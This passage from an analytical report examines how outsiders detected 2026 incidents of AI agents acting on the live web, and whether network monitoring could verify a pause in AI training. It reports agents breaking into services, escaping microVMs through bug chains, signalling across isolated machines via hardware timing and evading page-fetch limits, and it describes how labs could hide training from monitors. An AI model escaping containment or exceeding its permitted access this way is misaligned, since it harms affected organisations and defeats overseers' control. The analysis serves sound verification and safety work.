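| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | Its own security logs | 20 July | Both companies' records matched |
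| OpenAI's package server | 8 May | About 26 May, by OpenAI staff | Internal observation | From the start | Certain |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July, by Anthropic | Transcripts | From the start | Certain |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August, by Anthropic | Transcripts | From the start | Certain |

Direct victims noticed quickly when the agents disrupted or broke into their services, but the victims of Anthropic's agents show that this isn't guaranteed. Outside researchers took about three to six months to find the cases nobody had recognised, and longer if the November scans came from agents. Laboratories could identify their own agents with certainty but did not always look for them. Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting a search it could have run months earlier.

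The table also shows that outsiders learned little about training. The clearest leaks from training runs are those of May on OpenAI's package server, and the public knows they came from training because OpenAI said so. The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened during evaluations, which the public also learned from the laboratories. The public evidence on the wiki and the cases linked to it is consistent with either training or evaluation.

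### Why no carrier or CDN raised the alarm

A carrier or CDN may have noticed something and kept quiet, and an intelligence agency that noticed would almost certainly have said nothing. It's also possible that none of them looked. The lack of a known detection therefore isn't evidence that external monitoring can't work, but nobody has shown it working on a real leak from a frontier laboratory.

The wiki posts would have been very hard for a carrier to notice. If each of the 17,000 edits used its own connection of 20 packets, a carrier that sampled 1 in 1,000 packets would have recorded about 340 packets over the whole incident, even if all the edits crossed its links. If 5% did, it would have recorded about 17. The agents also read the wiki, which would have added records, but the total would still have been tiny. The wiki's moderators, however, saw edits rise from about two a year to 13,000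 in a week.

The requests to the Department of Education were much more concentrated. On the same assumptions, 200,000 requests in a day would leave about 4,000 sampled records if the carrier saw them all, but those records would show a Portuguese archive contacting a US government website. A CDN that served the website could have noticed the burst and might have read the "oai" tags, but it would also have seen the archive's address as the source. The archive was in a better position because it received the requests before passing them on.

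One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet. Carriers and security companies are good at detecting scans, so somebody may well have recorded this one. But scans are so common that few people investigate their source, and nothing in the connections would have pointed to an AI evaluation.

### Leaks that left no public record

Outside researchers could find only leaks that had left something on a public website that the website had kept. This creates survivorship bias, because the leaks they could study differ from those whose traces have disappeared. An agent that posts thousands of messages on a wiki is easy to find months later, while one that only searches and reads web pages leaves its traces in private logs, which companies may delete after a few weeks.

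The surviving records also have gaps. Users of urlquery.net can keep their scans private, so Cable and colleagues could not rule out successful attacks they never saw. Some deleted posts on the German wiki cannot be recovered.

The searches were also biased towards agents that resembled those already known. Volunteers looked for the names, phrases and questions from the German wiki, which was a poor way to find other developers' agents. OpenAI's agents were unusually easy to recognise because so many put the company's name in their posts and packages. The large number of discoveries linked to OpenAI therefore doesn't show that other laboratories had fewer leaks.

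Anthropic's reviews offer a rough check on how much outsiders miss, because the company found its incidents without relying on public traces. Outsiders had not publicly linked any of the four incidents to Anthropic before it disclosed them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such incidents that outsiders catch runs from zero to about half. Even this range assumes that the four incidents were independent, but they all involved environments from the same evaluation partner.

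For the same reason, the table probably understates the delays. It includes only leaks that somebody discovered, so it omits any that began in early 2026 and remain hidden, whose delays would be longer. The urlquery.net scans continued until at least 16 September, a week before the researchers published their study and nearly two weeks after the wiki story had made public what to look for.

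## Using outside monitoring to check a pause in training

Anyone who uses outside monitoring to check a pause in training has to decide what finding no leak means. On most days there will be no leak to see, whether or not the laboratory has stopped training. The volunteers who looked for leaks in 2026 didn't have this problem, because they could count every find as a success and lost only time when they found nothing.

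### What a pause agreement would have to check

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that countries will need ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs. A run might be unauthorised because it uses more computation than the agreement allows or because it has no licence. Detection methods should miss few violations and give warning before the violator gains a meaningful lead.

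A pause mostly concerns training runs. The data centres would still be there, and many of them would keep running existing models for customers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks, which would look roughly like this in a pause:

1. Check that the laboratory's account of what its chips did is true.
2. Check that the declared work follows the rules, so that a "test", for example, really is a test.
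3. Check that known data centres do no large undeclared jobs on the side.
4. Check that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips.

If a laboratory refuses to cooperate and declares nothing, an outsider has to look for hidden data centres and for secret work in known ones. Web requests could help most with known data centres, because a data centre looks much the same from a satellite whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model, and its electricity use may not change much either. A search request from a rollout is at least some evidence of what the chips are doing.

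However, web monitoring covers only part of what a pause might prohibit. A laboratory could pretrain a new model without sending any requests. The traffic also doesn't reveal the model's size. Suppose two laboratories use the settings of the earlier example, one to train a model with 7 billion parameters and the other to train a model with a trillion. Each run sends 81,920 requests per step, but the larger one needs about 140 times as much computation if both models use all their parameters for every token. If the agreement limited computation, the observer couldn't tell from the requests which laboratory had exceeded the limit.

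### Internet traffic among national technical means

National technical means are a state's own methods of checking another party's compliance without that party's permission. Wasil and colleagues list five for AI. The table's last column gives the evasion techniques they suggest, and its middle column shows how each method would apply to a training pause in which products keep running.

| Method | What it could show during a pause | How a violator might evade it |
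|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing, such as satellite and heat images | New or hidden data centres, but not what the chips are doing | Underground sites, concealed cooling |
| Whistleblowers | Almost anything the staff know | Secrecy, a smaller team |
| Energy monitoring | Roughly how much computation a site does | Disguised energy use, a site inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Shipments of chips | Local production, older chips |
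| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Shell companies |

The list doesn't include internet traffic. Wasil and colleagues call their selection an initial step rather than a comprehensive overview, so the omission doesn't mean that they considered traffic and rejected it. One of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification is national intelligence work, which includes signals intelligence (the interception of communications) and so could cover internet traffic. A state may be able to do this work alone, but they note that it is more adversarial than the other layers, that third parties can't easily verify the results, and that its effectiveness is unclear.

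Third parties would have particular trouble with network evidence. A government that accused a foreign laboratory based on intercepted traffic would have to reveal which links it can tap or ask others to trust the accusation without seeing the evidence. If the laboratory were in the government's own country, surveillance law might stop the government from collecting the traffic, but it could send inspectors instead.

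Wasil and colleagues compare a set of imperfect methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. In an invented example, whistleblowers would expose 30% of secret runs and energy monitoring 20%, independently of each other, so together they would catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Adding a web monitor that independently catches half of all runs would raise this to 72%, while one that catches 2% would raise it to 45%.

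Staff are a more promising source on a training run that never touches the web, because they can still report it. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for verified information and point to the US securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The regulator paid $83 million to three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. A determined government could still prevent its engineers from contacting anyone abroad.

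### What a monitor inside the data centre would see

Three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe work on or right beside the chips. Security features in the chip could log what it does, and inspectors would analyse the logs without learning the laboratory's secrets. Sensors could measure power use and other physical signals to check that the declared work adds up to the site's total. A network tap could copy the data that passes between chips for comparison with what the laboratory says it is running.

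This kind of tap sits inside the cluster, where chips exchange gradients, rather than on an internet cable. A large training run has to send gradients between chips even if it never sends a web request.

Another option is to limit bandwidth, the rate at which groups of chips can exchange data. Wasil and colleagues mention networking limits as something an agreement might impose. Such a limit could work because a chatbot's output is tiny compared with an update to its weights. A group of chips that writes 100,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes per token, sends out 0.4 megabytes a second. The gradients of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes each, come to 2 terabytes per update. Sending one update at 0.4 megabytes a second would take 58 days. With a limit a hundred times looser, it would still take 14 hours. But somebody has to inspect the cables to verify the limit, and a laboratory could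 try to get around it by exchanging updates less often, as described below.

All these methods need the owner's permission, and most need new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the chip-based layers until those layers improve substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation. A carrier or CDN could also start monitoring web traffic fairly soon, which is probably the best argument for this kind of monitoring.

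Some of the most useful records already exist inside the laboratories. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that the company now requires for all RL training and evaluations in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers. An inspector who could audit those records and confirm that they were complete would have little need for sampled flow records.

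### Why a trace counts for more than silence

Suppose an observer starts with a 30% belief that a laboratory is still training during a declared pause. If the pause is real, there is a 1% chance that something misleading turns up anyway, such as a test that looks like training. If the laboratory is training on the live web, it leaves a recognisable trace half the time. Bayes' theorem then gives these probabilities that training continues:

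After a trace: 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.150 / 0.157, or about 96%

After silence: 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.150 / 0.843, or about 18%

Now suppose the laboratory trains offline, so that only an occasional containment failure gives it away, 2% of the time.

| How a secret run would train | Chance that it leaves a trace | Probability of training after a trace | Probability of training after silence |
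|---|---|---|---|
| On the live web | 50% | 96% | 18% |
| Offline | 2% | 46% | 30% |

If training uses the live web, finding a trace multiplies the odds that training is under way by 50, while finding none only halves them. A trace is strong evidence because real pauses rarely produce one. Finding no trace would be similarly strong evidence of a pause only if secret runs almost always left one. If they did so 90% of the time, finding none would lower the probability of training from 30% to 4%.

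If any training would be done offline, finding no trace lowers the probability that the laboratory is breaking the pause only from 30% to 29.8%. Finding a trace raises it to 46%, which is reason to ask the laboratory for an explanation or request an inspection, but weak grounds for an accusation.

Waiting longer helps little if a secret run would probably be offline, because a run that is offline this week will probably be offline next week too. If the figures above apply to each week separately, four silent weeks lower the probability to about 3% for a run on the live web. But an observer who thinks there is an 80% chance that a secret run would be offline should lower the 30% only to 25% after four silent weeks, and to 24% after ten. By then the observer can be fairly sure that any secret run is offline, but still can't tell whether there is one.

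Longer monitoring also produces more false leads. If a misleading trace has a 1% chance of appearing each week, a real pause would produce at least one in a year 41% of the time. And 1% is a low estimate if products and tests continue. If the chance of a misleading trace is 10%, whether or not the laboratory is also training, finding a trace raises the probability of training to 70% in the live-web case and 34% in the offline case.

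All these inputs are guesses, but the split between live and offline training affects the result more than any plausible change to the 30%. The laboratories' announcements in 2026 give some evidence about that split.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Both companies voluntarily paused some work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, but each pause left out some activity that an outsider might mistake for training.

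| Date | Company | What stopped or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July | OpenAI | Use of frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI | RL training on the latest models intended for release |
| Announced on 31 August | Anthropic | Some training, outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, in-house tests |
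| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| From the restart on 1 October | OpenAI | Frontier training resumed without live internet access |
| Reported on 11 October | Anthropic | Live web access ended for internal evaluations |

The August pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two weeks, but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products and other research also continued. A pause agreement with the same terms would have been very hard to check from web traffic, because the smaller runs it allowed could have sent the same kinds of requests as the paused one.

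Anthropic disclosed its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the scope of the pause only as "some" training.

Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that a model reached the web through a misconfigured DNS server on 20 September, and that OpenAI then suspended its main training for almost two weeks. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, dates the incident to 2 September. RL training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, which is 11 days after Kitson's date but more than four weeks after KSL's, so Kitson's date fits a pause of almost two weeks much better.

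OpenAI announced the move to offline training on 23 October. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* covers the places where the company trains and evaluates frontier models internally, as distinct from the settings where customers use released models. The models now train on a stored copy of the web, and Kitson reports that this will continue until OpenAI has developed stronger security measures. The company can therefore reverse the policy. The policy also concerns the most advanced models, so an outsider shouldn't assume that every smaller run is offline.

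Anthropic's October change had a different scope, covering live web access in internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to escape the limits of its page-fetching tool. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for internal evaluations. This was not an announcement that Claude trains offline.

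Anthropic's change could even help outside observers. If the company's internal tests no longer reach the live web, observers can't mistake them for training there, so a trace from one of its research clusters becomes slightly better evidence of training.

### Comparing outside traffic with the declared pauses

The declared pauses could serve as a field test of outside monitoring. If a search provider or CDN could see requests from OpenAI's training runs, those requests should have dropped when OpenAI paused, and the size of the drop would show how much of the traffic came from training.

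The public records are poorly suited to checking a pause. The urlquery.net scans that Cable and colleagues studied cover the August pause, but most of the activity had already collapsed in June, so there was little left to drop. The scans also end four days before the September incident. A company with private logs would be in a better position, but it would face several other problems.

One problem is timing, because OpenAI's August announcement gives the length of the RL pause but no start or end date. If the pause fell between 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and 18 August, it could have started on any of 16 days. An analyst who tried all 16 would have a good chance of finding a dip by accident. The dip might also have another cause, since OpenAI had separately stopped research jobs that could use internet tools, and those would have included work other than training.

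Growth in product use could also hide the drop. Suppose a laboratory's products send 100 million page requests a day and the example training run sends another 11.8 million. Pausing the run should cut the total by about 11%. But Cloudflare saw AI page fetches grow fifteenfold in 2025, or about 11% every two weeks if growth was steady. If product requests grew at that rate, the total would be 112 million a day in the two weeks before the pause and 111 million a day in the first two weeks of it.

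An analyst could correct for steady growth in traffic by comparing traffic during the pause with traffic before and after it, or by subtracting the trend at other AI companies. Neither method would help much if a new product came out in the same month.

The September pause seems a better test in two respects. Its dates are clearer, and OpenAI stopped evaluating its most capable models as well as training them, which removes the hardest confounder to deal with. But training resumed without access to the live web, so on 2 October an observer would probably have seen the same lack of traffic from OpenAI's research clusters as a week earlier, even though RL training had restarted. There may not have been much traffic before the pause either, because the model got out through a misconfigured server, which suggests that OpenAI already meant that environment to be closed.

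Tests run by other organisations can also be mistaken for training. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. An observer who correctly recognised Claude's behaviour in that traffic would have been wrong to conclude that Anthropic was training a model.

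Some new evidence also suggests that outsiders missed a lot of the unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents. Volunteers had found 14 or more websites by September. By late October, according to KSL, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about such activity. The two figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't give a detection rate.

### What still gets out of offline training

The 2% chance of a trace in the offline case is hard to replace with a measurement, but OpenAI has tested how well its new barriers hold. It told its strongest models to break out and connect to the internet, and used hundreds of billions of tokens on the attempts. Kitson reports that some models escaped from microVMs, the small virtual machines that isolate each task, by exploiting a chain of bugs. Others passed messages between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. OpenAI says its monitoring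 now catches every attempt, but accepts that future models may find unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, which also examined OpenAI's systems, found several more vulnerabilities.

These results show that an offline run can leak, but not how often one would, because most training tasks don't instruct the model to escape. The incidents of May and July suggest that some agents try to escape without being told to when the internet would help them score well. OpenAI has since fixed the flaws it found, and a stored copy of the web gives an agent less reason to look for the real one.

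Any leak should also be brief. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and that research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

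If the example run escaped at its full rate of 137 requests a second and stopped 35 seconds later, it would send about 4,800 requests. A carrier that sampled 1 in 1,000 packets and carried 5% of the connections would keep about five records. At 1 in 10,000, it would most likely keep none. The 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the instruction to stop, so slower detection would leave more records. In August, OpenAI was aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem. In half an hour, the run would send about 246,000 requests at the same rate, and the carrier would keep about 240 records if it sampled 1 in 1,000 packets.

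The operator of the website or service that an agent reached would be more likely to notice, as in the earlier incidents, unless the 4,800 requests were spread over thousands of sites.

A laboratory that wanted to cheat on a pause could use the same barriers to hide its training. Offline training has drawbacks, and OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But developers have good safety reasons to accept these drawbacks even if nobody is monitoring them. As laboratories get better at containing their agents, outsiders will see less of any training, whether or not the pause permits it.

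Even with a stored copy of the web, some connections remain. The copy needs refreshing, but a crawler that identifies itself can do that weeks before the run. Connections for monitoring and testing probably go to a few fixed destinations. An observer near the data centre might notice them, but a company has many ordinary reasons to connect its own systems.

### Training spread over several sites

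A training run that spans several data centres sends a different kind of traffic between them. This traffic doesn't depend on web searches, so it continues when the model's tools are offline. It also matters more if a violator is hiding the run. Wasil and colleagues point out that spreading chips over several smaller sites weakens the methods that look for large buildings and high energy use, and Baker and colleagues write that a verifier would have to rule out large scattered collections of chips, among other things.

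In the simplest arrangement, every site holds a full copy of the model, trains it on its own share of the data and exchanges gradients with the others. For a trillion-parameter model with 2 bytes per gradient value, each of two sites would send the other 2 terabytes at every update. With one update a minute, that takes 2 × 10¹² × 8 / 60 bits a second, or about 267 gigabits a second in each direction.

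Developers can greatly reduce the traffic between sites. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site makes many updates on its own before the sites combine their results. In the researchers' experiments, it performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication, although the models were far smaller than frontier ones. Sites can also round the numbers they exchange, for example to 4 bits instead of 16.

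RL training can also be split so that one site updates the weights and sends them to the others, which only run rollouts and return text. In the example step, 4,096 rollouts of 50,000 tokens each would come to less than a gigabyte of text, so nearly all the traffic would be weights sent out from the first site.

| Arrangement for a trillion-parameter model | Sent each time | Interval | Average rate |
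|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients at every update | 2 terabytes | 1 minute | 267 gigabits a second |
| Combined results every 500 updates | 2 terabytes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0.53 gigabits a second |
| The same, rounded to 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0.13 gigabits a second |
| New weights sent to a rollout site | 2 terabytes | 10 minutes | 27 gigabits a second |

Packet sampling would not hide these exchanges. Two terabytes fill about 1.3 billion full-size packets, so a carrier that recorded only 1 in 10,000 would still have about 130,000 records of a single exchange. By contrast, most web requests in the earlier examples left no record. The exchanges might also have a recognisable timing pattern, since all the sites have to take part at about the same time.

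A carrier can only monitor traffic that crosses its network. Large companies often connect their data centres with private links, and some lease dark fibre, which is cable that the customer operates with its own equipment. The cable's owner then keeps no flow records, because it doesn't handle the traffic. An intelligence agency could tap the fibre if it knew where to look.

Monitors would also have difficulty telling training from other traffic between data centres. Backups, copies of customers' files and new model weights sent to product servers can all run to terabytes. A link running at 267 gigabits a second around the clock would be unusual enough to justify questions, but at 0.13 gigabits a second it would carry less than a fast home connection can. A developer could also spread each exchange evenly over the eight hours, so that the traffic no longer came in regular bursts.

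If each site trains a full copy of the model, the memory required limits how small the site can be. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, the gradients and the records that the training algorithm keeps. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 terabytes, or 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each, before counting memory for the data. Splitting each copy between sites would allow smaller sites, but they would have to exchange intermediate results constantly, which would slow training and create more traffic to notice.

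Low-communication training also has drawbacks that small experiments may not show, such as slower learning when many sites take part. A violator who accepted them might not need a network, because two terabytes fit on one portable drive, which a courier could carry between sites in the same city every eight hours.
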